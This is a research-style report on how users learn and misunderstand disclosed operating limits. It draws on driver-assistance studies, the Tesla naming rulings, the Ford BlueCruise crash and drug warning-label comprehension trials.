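# Whether users understand disclosed operating limits of automated systems

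## Operating limits, how users are told of them, and how understanding is measured

A product's operating limits define the conditions in which its makers designed it to work safely and reliably. Cars that steer themselves, medicines and AI assistants all have them. Ford's driver assistance system BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel only on "Blue Zone" roads, which are limited-access highways with detailed digital maps, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). People who take nitrates for chest pain must not take sildenafil (Viagra), because the two drugs together can lower blood pressure dangerously. An AI assistant such as ChatGPT can state a falsehood as fluently as a fact, so its answers need to be checked before anyone acts on them where a mistake would be serious.

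Makers often handle limits by disclosure, which means telling users about a limit and relying on them to stay within it. Cars come with manuals, medicines come with labels or leaflets, and AI assistants usually carry a disclaimer, a short standing notice that the output may be wrong or is not professional advice. The alternative is runtime enforcement, which means designing the system to prevent or interrupt use outside a limit while it is running. Ford uses both in BlueCruise. The car will not enter hands-free mode away from a Blue Zone road, whether or not the driver knows which roads are on the map. On a Blue Zone road the driver must still watch the traffic, and Ford relies on instructions in the manual to ensure this, backed by a camera that checks where the driver is looking.

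### The levels of driving automation

The usual vocabulary for these systems comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, better known as J3016, published by SAE International (2021), a standards body for vehicle engineers. It sorts driving features into six levels according to which driving tasks the human and the system each perform. In the table, "fallback" means taking over when the system fails or reaches the limits of the conditions it is designed for.

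| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Operational design domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | User, who must be ready | Limited |
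| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. These can include road type, speed, weather, time of day, a geographical boundary, or the presence of lane markings. The manufacturer defines the ODD, and SAE International notes that its decision may reflect expected revenue and risk management as well as what the technology can do. Each feature has a single ODD, and all of its conditions must hold at once, so a feature can be outside its ODD because of the road type even when the weather is dry and the lane markings are clear.

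Levels 2 and 3 differ in who must watch the road. In partial automation (Level 2), the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches throughout. In conditional automation (Level 3), the car does all the driving in set conditions, and the driver must take over when asked. The public chart from SAE (2021) describes the Level 2 duty as "You must constantly supervise these support features" and the Level 3 duty as "When the feature requests, you must drive". J3016 compares the Level 3 request to a fire alarm, which a person can respond to without having watched it. A Level 3 driver may look away but must stay able to notice the request, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after making it.

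The levels also differ in who has to know the ODD. Under J3016, designers build every Level 3 and Level 4 feature to monitor its own ODD and to refuse to operate outside it. At Levels 1 and 2, which carry no such condition, the driver decides whether it is appropriate to switch the system on, and so needs to know the limits as well as watch the road. A maker can still add enforcement at Level 2, as Ford did with the Blue Zones. J3016 imposes no requirements on anyone. A level records the maker's design intent, together with the instructions to the user, and does not change with the user's actual conduct. In SAE International's own example, a person who has fallen asleep behind the wheel of a Level 3 car is still officially the one ready to take over.

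Two of the makers that developed Level 3 systems have since returned to Level 2. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which German regulators approved in late 2021, worked only in congested motorway traffic, by day, in fair weather and on mapped roads, according to *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026) on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. The new S-Class no longer offers it. BMW has left Level 3 off its facelifted 7 Series, citing weak demand, according to Padeanu's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026), though the company is still developing the technology. Meanwhile, driver assistance is taking on more tasks, according to *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* in the German trade publication Autohaus, so drivers have to know the limits of systems that do more of the driving.

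### From a stated limit to an action

A driver can learn about a limit from the system's name, the owner's manual, the dashboard display or an orientation at the dealership. *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund, mentions all four. Drivers surveyed for *What's in a name?* expected to consult various sources on how to use a Level 2 system, so a maker cannot rely on any single source. Patients can learn about a drug's limits from the label, the leaflet, the prescriber or the pharmacist. Users of an AI assistant can learn about its limits from the disclaimer near the text box, the terms of use and any uncertainty stated in the answer.

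Disclosure through any of these channels works only if five steps succeed. The maker must state the limit, and the user must then see the statement, understand it, recall it at the right moment and act on it.

This chain is a simplified form of the communication-human information processing model, or C-HIP, which the psychologist Michael Wogalter and colleagues developed in research on warnings. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) presents a version in which a source sends a message through a channel to a receiver, who has to pay attention to it and comprehend it. The receiver's attitudes, beliefs and motivation then influence whether the message changes behaviour. *Preface to the Special Issue* (Mayhorn and Wogalter) describes a later version that splits attention into two stages (switching to the warning, then staying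 with it long enough to take it in) and places memory beside comprehension. It also accounts for surroundings, such as poor lighting or the presence of other people. A block at any stage can keep the message from going further.

The five-step chain includes belief and motivation in its final step, which makes a common case easy to miss. A driver may have read, understood and remembered that the car needs supervision, but still not quite believe it after months of commuting without a fault.

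An owner's manual may omit a specific operating limit. Above 65 mph, adaptive cruise control in the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford told the NTSB that it chose this design because the sensors can mistake signs and overpasses for stopped cars, and sudden, unnecessary braking endangers surrounding traffic. The owner's manual has general warnings about cruise control but does not specifically state this limit.

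Recall needs its own step because the statement and the hazard are often far apart. Wogalter and colleagues conclude that warnings work best close to the hazard in both time and space, and they cite an experiment in which 98% of participants noticed a warning on the filing cabinet they were using. By contrast, owners read a manual's warning about stopped vehicles, if at all, in a parked car, months before they encounter one on a highway.

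This example uses invented numbers to show the effect of successive moderate losses. Suppose a carmaker states a limit clearly and sells 1,000 cars.

- 60% of buyers read the statement, which leaves 600.
- 80% of those understand it, which leaves 480.
- 70% of those recall it in time, which leaves 336.
- 80% of those act on it, which leaves about 269.

Multiplying the four percentages gives 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.80 ≈ 0.27, so about 27% of buyers comply because of the disclosure, even though none of the percentages looks alarming by itself. Others may stay within the limit out of habit or caution, without knowing of it. Rewriting the text until every reader understands it raises the total only to about 34%. Getting every buyer to read it raises the total to about 45%, the largest gain available from any single step. If the maker never states the limit, the total is zero.

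Multiplying the percentages is valid only when each is measured among people who passed the previous step. For example, the recall rate has to come from owners who understood the limit, not from all owners. The result also describes a single occasion, whereas a driver has to remember and act on the limit every time it applies.

Real data match the chain only in part. *The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (Purmehdi, Legoux and colleagues, 2017) pooled 243 effect sizes from 66 articles, each expressed as a correlation, r, where 0 means that the label made no difference. For labels that urge people to cut down or stop, the effect was .32 on attention, .37 on comprehension, .31 on recall, .22 on judgment and .18 on behaviour, which is roughly the decline expected from the chain. For labels about safe use, the effect was .29 on comprehension and .21 on judgment, but .39 on behaviour,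 the largest of the five.

The second result deserves some weight because an operating limit is more like a safe-use label than a plea to stop smoking. It does not refute the arithmetic, since correlations from different studies do not show what share of one group completes each step. But it is evidence against assuming that behaviour must always be worse than comprehension. Perhaps people can follow a plain instruction at the point of use, such as to put on gloves, without being able to explain the hazard afterwards.

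### What each kind of measurement captures

Wogalter and colleagues write that researchers would ideally judge every warning by whether people comply with it in real settings. This is usually too expensive or risky, and very few warnings in use have been tested for effectiveness. Many studies therefore measure a step that comes before compliance, or ask people what they intend to do and use their answers as a proxy for behavior.

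An opinion survey records what people believe or expect. For its survey on system names, IIHS asked more than 2,000 drivers whether acts such as texting or napping would be safe while using a given Level 2 system. It told them only the system's name, not the brand of car, so their answers show what the name alone suggests. A survey of this kind can detect overtrust, which is trust in a system beyond what it can do, before anyone has sat in the car. It cannot measure what owners know after reading the manual or what they do on the road.

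A comprehension test measures understanding with questions that have right answers. IIHS showed 80 volunteers videos filmed from behind the wheel of a 2017 Mercedes-Benz E-Class and asked them whether adaptive cruise control and lane centering were active, and if not, why not. Half of the volunteers first had a short lesson on the dashboard icons. Most volunteers without the lesson struggled to identify when lane centering was inactive. Many who had the lesson could identify this, but often could not explain why the feature had stopped.

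The lesson thus reduced mode confusion, which is believing that a system is in one operating state when it is in another (a long-known hazard in aviation). It did less to improve the driver's mental model, meaning their understanding of what the system can and cannot do. Knowing that lane centering is off allows a driver to steer, and also knowing that it stops when the lane lines fade helps them anticipate the next interruption. The two questions about the same icon produced quite different scores, so researchers who used only the first would have reported that the lesson succeeded.

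The pass mark for such a test is also a matter of choice. For pictorial safety symbols, Wogalter and colleagues report a minimum of 67% comprehension under an international standard and 85% under the American one, so a symbol that 75% of people understand would meet only the international standard. Makers of some medicines put their labels through formal comprehension tests before sale. Memory tests measure the next step, whether people remember a warning, by giving them a surprise quiz after they have seen it once in passing. In one experiment that Wogalter and colleagues cite, people who remembered a warning were more likely to comply with it, which makes recall a useful but imperfect sign of compliance.

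Observing behaviour can reveal overreliance that a questionnaire misses. Overreliance means acting on overtrust, either by accepting wrong output or by failing to supervise. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes a study by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab in which many drivers using Tesla's Autopilot quickly learned the timing of its attention reminders. Some used that knowledge to continue distracting activities, pausing just long enough to stop the alerts. These drivers were overrelying on the system, but they would presumably have done well on a quiz about the reminders, since they understood the rule well enough to get around it.

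Observation also has a weakness, because it seldom reveals why people act as they do. A driver looking at a phone may never have heard of the limit, may have forgotten it, or may know it and not care. Clearer wording would help in the first case and a timely reminder in the second, but neither would do much in the third.

Crash and harm records are the least direct measure of whether users understand operating limits. IIHS (2024) found little evidence in crash records and insurance data that partial automation prevents collisions. That result concerns the systems' safety in use, but it doesn't show whether drivers misunderstand the limits, since drivers can ignore a limit for years without crashing or respect it and still be hit. The NTSB concluded that the data federal regulators collect on crashes with partial automation are probably not comprehensive.

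A crash that appears as one entry in a table can have several causes and involve both a disclosed limit and an undisclosed one. In San Antonio, Texas, in February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode struck a stationary Honda at about 75 mph, killing the Honda's driver. Investigators found that the Ford driver had relied too heavily on the automation and was paying attention to the infotainment system. They also found that the Honda's driver was impaired by alcohol, and may have stopped in the lane for that reason, and that the Ford's systems had failed to detect and respond to the stopped car. Ford told drivers in its manual, "You are responsible for keeping your eyes on the road at all times," but did not tell them there that the cruise control would not slow for a stationary vehicle above 65 mph.

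## What car manuals say, and what names and advertising say

Ford's manual for the Mustang Mach-E left out the 65 mph limit on the cruise control's response to stationary vehicles. Drivers could not have learned of the limit from the manual, however well it was worded or laid out.

The limit applies to a car that broke down before the Ford came within range, but not to one that brakes to a halt in front of it. Ford set the limit to avoid false alarms and the needless slowing they cause, known as phantom braking. At higher speeds the sensors have to judge objects farther away, and Ford representatives told the NTSB that the system is more likely to pick the wrong target at long range. Ford accepted that the system would miss some vehicles so that it would make fewer such errors, and it believes the rest of the industry weighs the risk the same way.

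That trade-off is defensible, but leaving the limit out of the manual is harder to defend, because the limit applies on the same roads where Ford lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. Hands-free mode works at up to 80 mph, so between 65 and 80 mph a driver can have both hands off the wheel while the cruise control does not respond to a stranded car. The speed limit was 70 mph on the stretch of Interstate 10 where the San Antonio crash happened.

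Drivers were also unlikely to discover the limit on their own. It doesn't apply below 65 mph, and above that speed the car can still slow for vehicles its sensors have already tracked moving. An owner might see the car stop behind other vehicles hundreds of times and reasonably conclude that it responds to stopped cars.

Ford's manual could have encouraged drivers to expect automatic emergency braking, a separate system, to fill the gap. According to the NTSB, the manual states that forward vehicle detection works up to the car's top speed, for both moving and stationary vehicles. It warns of limited detection of "vehicles at night without tail lights" but does not specifically address the difficulty of detecting stationary ones. Ford's representatives were much plainer in meetings with investigators, saying they would not expect the current generation of these systems, which combine radar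 and camera data, to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake at highway speed in the dark.

Ford tells owners that the cruise control is "not a crash warning or avoidance system" and that they must watch the road. It can argue that this covers the case in general terms, since a driver who does watch the road needs no list of exceptions. The argument has some merit, because nobody could list every situation in which the system might fail, and a manual that tried would make the important ones hard to find. But this limit is a fixed speed, chosen in advance, at which the car's response to a familiar hazard changes, so Ford could have stated it in one sentence. A driver who had read that sentence would have had a reason to stay alert on a fast road, even after weeks of faultless stops on slower ones.

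Tesla has been more forthcoming about a similar weakness. According to Auto Dealer Today, the company has said that Full Self-Driving, its most advanced driver assistance package, cannot recognise or respond to "static objects and road debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones" and much else. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) argued that this disclaimer was not enough. Makers have to state a system's limits, but owners also have to see the statement, and they usually see other messages first.

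### Manuals, salespeople and demonstrations

Reliable figures for how many owners read their manuals are scarce. Researchers more often give volunteers the text and ask what they learned from it. Their results describe a best case, because many owners may never read the manual.

*Consumer Driving Automation System Education*, a study that compared the owner's manual with videos, found that participants understood the technology's purpose with more confidence than specifics such as how to activate a feature, what its alerts meant and when to use it. Operating limits are among those specifics. People who saw the videos reported feeling more familiar with the technology than people who had only the manual, and several would have preferred to watch a video first and then turn to the manual for detail. Feeling familiar with the technology does not mean knowing its limits, though, and the preference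 for video suggests that a limit printed only in the manual will reach mainly the more diligent owners.

Dealers could make up for unread manuals, and IIHS has suggested that they offer an orientation to the dashboard displays. *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020) describes a 2017 study in which researchers conducted blind interviews with salespeople for six car brands around Boston. The quality of the explanations varied widely, and many salespeople gave inadequate or inaccurate information about safety-critical systems. Inaccurate information may leave a buyer worse informed than no explanation would.

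Training does not have to depend on the salesperson. Researchers for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2025), a charity funded by American motoring clubs, presented four ideas to a workshop: a booklet, a video on the car's centre screen while the car is parked, a live demonstration in the vehicle, and interactive training during a drive. A carmaker could build the video and the interactive training into the car, where they would also reach people who buy it second-hand or borrow it and never meet a dealer.

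### What a name suggests

Most people hear a system's name before they open a manual, and many hear it without owning the car. The 2019 IIHS survey on system names covered five then on the market: Tesla's Autopilot, Cadillac's Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPilot Assist, BMW's Driving Assistant Plus, and Traffic Jam Assist, used by both Audi and Acura. Each driver answered questions about two of the names, chosen at random.

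Of the drivers who answered about Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or less for each of the other names. They were also substantially more likely to think it safe to read a book, text, talk on a cellphone or look at the scenery. Six percent thought a nap would be all right, compared with 3% for the other names.

Only 27% thought it safe to take their hands off the wheel with Super Cruise, even though it was the hands-free system, as Autoblog (2019) pointed out. Drivers who went by the names alone would have trusted Tesla's system too much for hands-free driving and Cadillac's too little.

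Some of the Autopilot effect may come from Tesla's reputation rather than the word itself. IIHS withheld the brands, but by 2019 many drivers would have recognised the name from the news. A more important limitation for disclosure is that the survey's respondents had no manual or training, so a carmaker can fairly object that real owners receive correct information along with the name. To answer that objection, researchers have to give people both the name and the correct information, then measure which has more influence on what they believe.

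### The same car under two names

In a 2019 study for the AAA Foundation, Singer and Jenness recruited 90 drivers around Washington, D.C., who had never driven a car with a Level 2 system. They trained them to use Super Cruise in a 2018 Cadillac CT6 with its badges covered. For half the drivers, the training materials called the system "DriveAssist" and stressed its limitations and the driver's responsibility. For the other half, the materials called it "AutonoDrive" and stressed its capabilities and the work it would save. Within each half, a third read a booklet, a third watched a video of about seven minutes and a third rode along on a demonstration drive.

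The researchers based both versions on Cadillac's guide and marketing, and report that neither contained false information or left out anything important for safety. The versions differed in emphasis. DriveAssist readers were told that it was "extremely important" to pay attention, while AutonoDrive readers were told that it was "important". The DriveAssist booklet had a photograph of a driver with her hands in her lap near the wheel, while the AutonoDrive driver was smiling with her hands behind her head. The narrator of the AutonoDrive video sounded energetic until he reached the limitations, which he read quickly and flatly.

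Calling the AutonoDrive text "accurate" is still generous, because it introduced the system as "self-driving" and as an "autonomous driving technology", and by SAE International's definitions no Level 2 system is either. The experiment therefore does not quite separate the effect of emphasis from the effect of error. It does closely resemble how companies have sold these systems, with a bold claim in the headline and the correct instructions further down.

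After the training, participants filled in a questionnaire, drove about 31 miles on a quiet highway with a researcher in the passenger seat, and then answered many of the same questions again. All but two of the 90 understood from the start that they could take their hands off the wheel but had to watch the road at all times. The two groups also gave similar answers to 16 of 17 questions about switching the system on, reading its displays and taking over from it. The exception was whether the system needs visible lane lines, which 96% of the DriveAssist group and 76% of the AutonoDrive group answered correctly. The groups differed widely in their answers about what the car could do and what they would do in it.

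| Measure | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Expected the car to avoid a vehicle moving over from the next lane | 4% | 42% |
| Expected it to avoid a collision when approaching stopped traffic | 67% | 91% |
| Expected it to slow down on a tight curve if the set speed was too high | 27% | 56% |
| More willing to drive while talking on a handheld phone | 13% | 45% |
| More willing to drive while eating | 27% | 65% |
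| Time with both hands away from the wheel | 77% | 88% |
| Time with feet away from the pedals | 54% | 70% |
| Took more than five seconds to take back the wheel | 6% | 23% |

The first five rows come from the questionnaire before the drive, and the last three from the drive itself. The AutonoDrive group was significantly more confident that the car would act on its own in all eight possible collisions the researchers asked about. Yet both groups had learned from their materials that the system detects vehicles only in front of the car.

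The takeover times need more caution than the rest of the table. Near the end of the outward leg, the car reached the edge of its mapped area and handed back control without advance notice, beeping and flashing a red light on the wheel. Singer and Jenness had chosen four seconds in advance as the boundary between an appropriate response and a slow one. At that boundary, the difference between DriveAssist and AutonoDrive was not statistically significant (p = .22, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large about one time in five). The five-second figures are more striking but rest on a handful of slow drivers. Researchers also often told slow drivers to take the wheel, and some participants may have been waiting for the expert beside them to speak up. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's 2020 fact sheet, *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially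 Automated Driving System*, lists the slower responses among the key findings without mentioning that the difference was not statistically significant at four seconds.

Other evidence makes an effect on takeovers plausible. Singer and Jenness cite a German simulator study of a Level 3 system by Körber, Baseler and Bengler, who gave drivers introductory material that either promoted or lowered trust. Drivers given the trust-promoting material spent more time looking away from the road, responded more slowly when they urgently needed to take over, and were more likely to crash. But Level 3 drivers are allowed to look away, so the result does not apply directly to a car like the Cadillac.

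Training mode made a significant difference to takeovers. People who had the live demonstration rated it the most useful kind of training, but they were the least likely to respond within four seconds. On a basic question about the operational design domain, 70% of them knew that the car had to be on a limited-access highway before the system would steer, compared with 97% of those who had the booklet or the video. The demonstration group had just watched someone let go of the wheel on a real road without anything going wrong, which may have impressed them more than the scripted account of limitations that followed.

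The drive narrowed some of the gaps between the two groups. Before it, they differed significantly on all eight collision questions, and afterwards on three. This was mostly because the DriveAssist group became more confident on five of the eight, while the AutonoDrive group's answers did not change significantly. The share of DriveAssist drivers who wrongly expected the car to slow down on the tight curve rose from 27% to 62%. The drive took place on an easy road in dry daylight, so it did not test such beliefs. Other gaps hardly changed. After the drive, 84% of the DriveAssist group knew that the system does not detect vehicles to the sides, compared with 44% of the AutonoDrive group.

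Recognizing that the name was misleading also did little to prevent overestimation. When the researchers asked afterwards, 42% of the AutonoDrive group agreed that the name made the technology sound more capable than it was, compared with 11% for DriveAssist, yet the AutonoDrive group as a whole still overestimated it. The name, the wording, the photographs and the demonstrator's manner all changed together, so the experiment is evidence about the marketing approach as a whole and cannot show how much of the effect is due to the name. *Driver Expectations of a Partial Driving Automation System*, a peer-reviewed article on the same research, concludes: "Accuracy of technical information does not guarantee understanding."

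### Whether it is enough that drivers were told

Carmakers criticized for the names of their systems generally respond that they accurately describe the systems' limits elsewhere. Tesla has insisted that its owner's manual and website make the need for human supervision clear, according to Automotive Report's *California threatens Tesla with 30-day suspension of sales license*. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said in 2019 that Tesla's manual clearly describes Autopilot's steering as a "hands-on feature", but added that "that message clearly hasn't reached everybody".

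The AutonoDrive experiment partly supports the makers' argument. Nearly all participants knew they had to keep watching the road, whichever name and photographs they had seen. So a company can communicate the duty to supervise, at least to people who go through the material.

The other half fails because the same people held false beliefs about what the car would do while they supervised it. Those beliefs matter even when a driver accepts the duty to supervise, because drivers can supervise more or less closely. Someone who expects the car to avoid a vehicle drifting in from the next lane has less reason to check that lane and more reason to think that a phone call is harmless. Willingness to use a handheld phone was more than three times as common in the AutonoDrive group, which fits this explanation.

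After California ruled against Tesla in December 2025, the company also said that "not one single customer came forward to say there's a problem", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025). The lack of complaints is weak evidence. Most of the AutonoDrive group would have had no complaint either, because drivers who overestimate a car don't know it and have nothing to complain about until the car fails to do something they expected.

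### Regulators and courts

California treated the names as a violation of state law. According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), Tesla began advertising its driver assistance as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" in May 2021, mainly on its website. Tesla said the system was designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not drive themselves then or in 2025. The DMV filed accusations against Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in November 2023, and Tesla later changed the second name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

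An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025 and concluded that both terms were misleading and broke state law. The judge described Tesla's naming as part of a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", as quoted in Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026), and proposed suspending both licences for 30 days. In December the DMV adopted the findings but softened the penalty. It put the manufacturing suspension permanently on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot" or have its dealer licence suspended.

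Insurance Journal reported that Tesla could avoid suspension by confirming either that it had stopped using the name "Autopilot" or that its cars could operate without active monitoring by a human. In February 2026, the California DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that the company had stopped using the name to market its cars in California and would avoid suspension.

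The remedy changes the marketing but not the car. The name is now "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", which combines a claim with a partial correction. Neither IIHS in 2019 nor Singer and Jenness tested a name of that kind, so it is still unknown whether drivers give more weight to the claim or to the correction.

Tesla complied with the ruling but did not accept it. According to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*, the company filed a complaint dated 13 February 2026 asking a California court to reverse the decision. It argued that the DMV had "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser, and it disputed what the agency had proved about consumers. The dispute is partly about what evidence should count. A regulator can judge a term by what it is likely to suggest, which surveys and experiments can test, or by whether it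 misled particular buyers.

Buyers who sue as a group face a stricter requirement to show that they saw a company's claim. A California case concerns Tesla's claim that cars sold since October 2016 had the hardware needed for full self-driving. A district judge had allowed thousands of customers to sue together because they had probably been exposed to the claim on Tesla's website. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court threw out that order on 16 October 2026. The three judges held that there were too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen. They did not rule on whether the claim was false, and the case continues.

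The judges' reasoning applies equally to manuals. A carmaker can hardly assume that buyers saw a warning deep in the owner's manual if a court cannot assume that they saw a prominent claim on the company's website.

Tesla needed regulators' approval before it could sell the system widely in Europe, so they could influence the name in advance. The company dropped the "Full Self-Driving" brand there in October 2026 to help secure that approval, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). Germany had called the name misleading, according to Lambert's *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (2026), and the European version is now called "Tesla Assisted Driving". In the United States it is still "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Researchers could now compare what owners believe under the two names, although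 American and European drivers differ in many other ways.

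## Whether people understand a written limit: evidence from drug labels

Drug labels provide the best evidence on whether people understand a written limit, because drug companies often have to test their wording on ordinary readers before they can sell a medicine. Regulators require this partly because a customer who picks a box off a pharmacy shelf may never discuss it with a doctor or pharmacist and has only the label to go by, much as the buyer of a second-hand car has only the manual. American law treats a drug as misbranded unless its required wording is "likely to be read and understood by the ordinary individual", according to the US Food and Drug Administration's guide *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010). European Union law has required companies since 2005 to consult patients about the leaflet in the box.

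American pharmacists used many of the warning stickers on pill bottles for decades without any evidence that patients understood them, according to Northwestern University Feinberg School of Medicine's *Researchers Simplify Prescription Bottle Warnings* (2010). When researchers did test the stickers, they were therefore measuring how well warnings work when their wording has not been tested beforehand.

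### Warning stickers on pill bottles

Davis, Wolf and colleagues (2006), in *Low Literacy Impairs Comprehension of Prescription Drug Warning Labels*, showed eight common warning stickers to 251 patients at a public hospital clinic in Shreveport, Louisiana. An interviewer asked what each sticker meant and wrote down the answer word for word. An answer counted as correct only if it covered every part of the message. Each patient then took a short reading test, scored by US school grade (sixth-graders are about 11 or 12 years old).

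| Sticker | Correct, sixth grade or below | Correct, seventh to eighth grade | Correct, ninth grade or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take with food | 78% | 86% | 86% |
| Do not chew or crush, swallow whole | 46% | 85% | 78% |
| Medication should be taken with plenty of water | 37% | 73% | 66% |
| Do not drink alcoholic beverages when taking this medication | 42% | 65% | 60% |
| For external use only | 8% | 64% | 78% |
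| Avoid prolonged or excessive exposure to sunlight (shortened) | 4% | 36% | 35% |
| Refrigerate, shake well, discard after (date) | 8% | 18% | 22% |
| No dairy, antacids or iron within an hour of taking the medicine (shortened) | 0% | 6% | 14% |

Davis and colleagues report that patients with low literacy were 3.4 times less likely to interpret the stickers correctly, after adjusting for age, sex, race and the number of medicines they took. This figure is an odds ratio, and it averages over stickers with very different gaps. Weak readers did nearly as well as strong ones on "Take with food" and far worse on "For external use only". Overall, patients in the middle literacy group did about as well as the best readers, so the literacy effect came almost entirely from the weakest group.

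Most people at every reading level failed to interpret the last three stickers correctly, which the researchers classed as multi-step. Some of these failures are due to the scoring. A patient who answered "put in refrigerator" got no credit for the seventh sticker, although they would at least have kept the medicine cold. Hwang, Tram and Knarr (2005), in *The effect of illustrations on patient comprehension of medication instruction labels*, scored partly correct answers separately and got more encouraging results. All 130 of their patients in Toronto fully understood three of five labels. But only 34% to 55% of interpretations of the two most complex labels were completely correct, so patients in this study also understood complex instructions less well than simple ones.

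Difficult wording may also explain part of that drop. In Shreveport, the odds of a wrong answer were 12.9 times as high for the two stickers with the hardest text as for the two with the easiest. But the two hardest stickers also had multi-step instructions, and eight stickers are too few to separate the effect of difficult wording from that of multiple steps.

A readability formula would not have caught every problem. Davis and colleagues used one based on sentence length and how common the words are, and it rated "For external use only" at first-grade level. The phrase is short, but it does not tell the patient to do anything.

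In *Misunderstanding of prescription drug warning labels among patients with low literacy*, Wolf, Davis and colleagues (2006) examined the answers of the 74 weakest readers. Some had understood the opposite of what was intended. One patient interpreted "Do not chew or crush, swallow whole" as "Chew it up so it will dissolve". Wolf and colleagues think weak readers often pick out one or two words they recognise and build a meaning around them. Several patients seem to have taken "external" for "extreme" and thought they should use extreme caution.

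Patients also misunderstood the pictures and colours. Some thought the picture on the "external use" sticker meant "radioactive". About 42% thought the colours showed how serious a warning was, and that a blue, white or green sticker was only a recommendation. Fewer than a third said they read the longer inserts that came with their medicines, so for most of them the sticker was the only written warning they would see.

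### Repeating an instruction and carrying it out

Davis and colleagues also tested dosing instructions, with 395 patients at clinics in Shreveport, Chicago and Jackson, Michigan. They showed each patient five prescription bottles and asked how the patient would take each medicine. *Patients Commonly Misunderstand Medication Instructions* (Lin, 2007) reports that 374 of the 1,975 answers, or 19%, were wrong. Most errors concerned the dose or how often to take it.

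Patients misunderstood 19% of labels on average, but someone who takes several medicines has a higher chance of misunderstanding at least one. According to California Healthline's *Patient Safety*, 46.3% of patients misunderstood at least one of the five labels, as did 37.7% of those with adequate literacy. If every patient had been equally likely to err on every label, the share would have been about 65% (1 − 0.81⁵). The actual share was lower, which means that some patients got several labels wrong while just over half got none wrong.

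One label in the study, for a cough medicine, read "Take two tablets by mouth twice daily". MDedge, a medical news service, reported that 84% of patients could state this instruction correctly. The researchers then asked those who could to count out a day's supply, using candy as pills. According to Patient Care Online's *Drug Labels Spell Trouble for Patients*, 70.7% of patients with low literacy stated the instruction correctly, but only 34.7% could count out the right number. The most common mistake was to count out two pills instead of four.

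Wolf, a co-author, blamed the "awkward wording" rather than the patients' arithmetic. The phrase requires readers to combine two numbers. A test that only asked patients to repeat the instruction would have missed the problem, because a person can repeat it perfectly without combining them.

NEJM Clinician points out that the patients' reading levels were close to those of the US population, so the results may not exaggerate the problem even though these clinics served mainly poor patients. A more serious gap is that the researchers did not check whether the people who misunderstood a label then took the medicine wrongly, as AHRQ PSNet's *Literacy and misunderstanding prescription drug labels* (2011) notes.

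### What plain wording gains

Wolf later led a trial of redesigned warning stickers with 500 patients at four clinics in Chicago and Shreveport. One group saw nine standard warnings, another saw the same warnings in plainer words, and a third saw the plain words with new icons that designers developed with patients. "For external use only" became "Use only on your skin". Northwestern University Feinberg School of Medicine reported that patients correctly interpreted 80% of the standard warnings, 91% of the plain ones and 92% of those with icons.

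Plain wording therefore removed more than half of the errors, at almost no cost. The icons made no significant difference overall but helped patients with weaker reading skills. Patients understood the standard warnings in this study much better than the stickers in the first Shreveport study, so the two studies' scores are not directly comparable.

An eleven-point gain in understanding raises compliance by less than eleven points if the other steps stay the same. In the invented example of 1,000 car buyers, 80% of those who read the statement understood it, the same share as for the standard stickers. If 91% understood it, compliance would rise from about 27% to about 31%. Wolf also recommended putting no more than two warnings on a bottle, because patients ignore some of them when there are more. That could make people more likely to notice the remaining warnings, a step that comes before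 understanding them.

### The European leaflet test

European regulators want evidence that patients can use a leaflet before they approve it. The European Commission's guideline, which Kosovo's medicines agency has republished as AKPPM's *KMAG 19 Readability* (2025), illustrates one way to get it:

1. The company lists the key messages and writes 12 to 15 questions about them, in different words from the leaflet's.
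2. An interviewer tries the questions on three to six people to check that they work.
3. The interviewer gives a full-colour copy of the leaflet to 10 new people, one at a time. They find the answer to each question, put it in their own words and explain what they would do.
4. The company revises the leaflet where people struggled, and repeats the test with new people until a group of 10 does well enough.
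5. Another 10 people try the final version.

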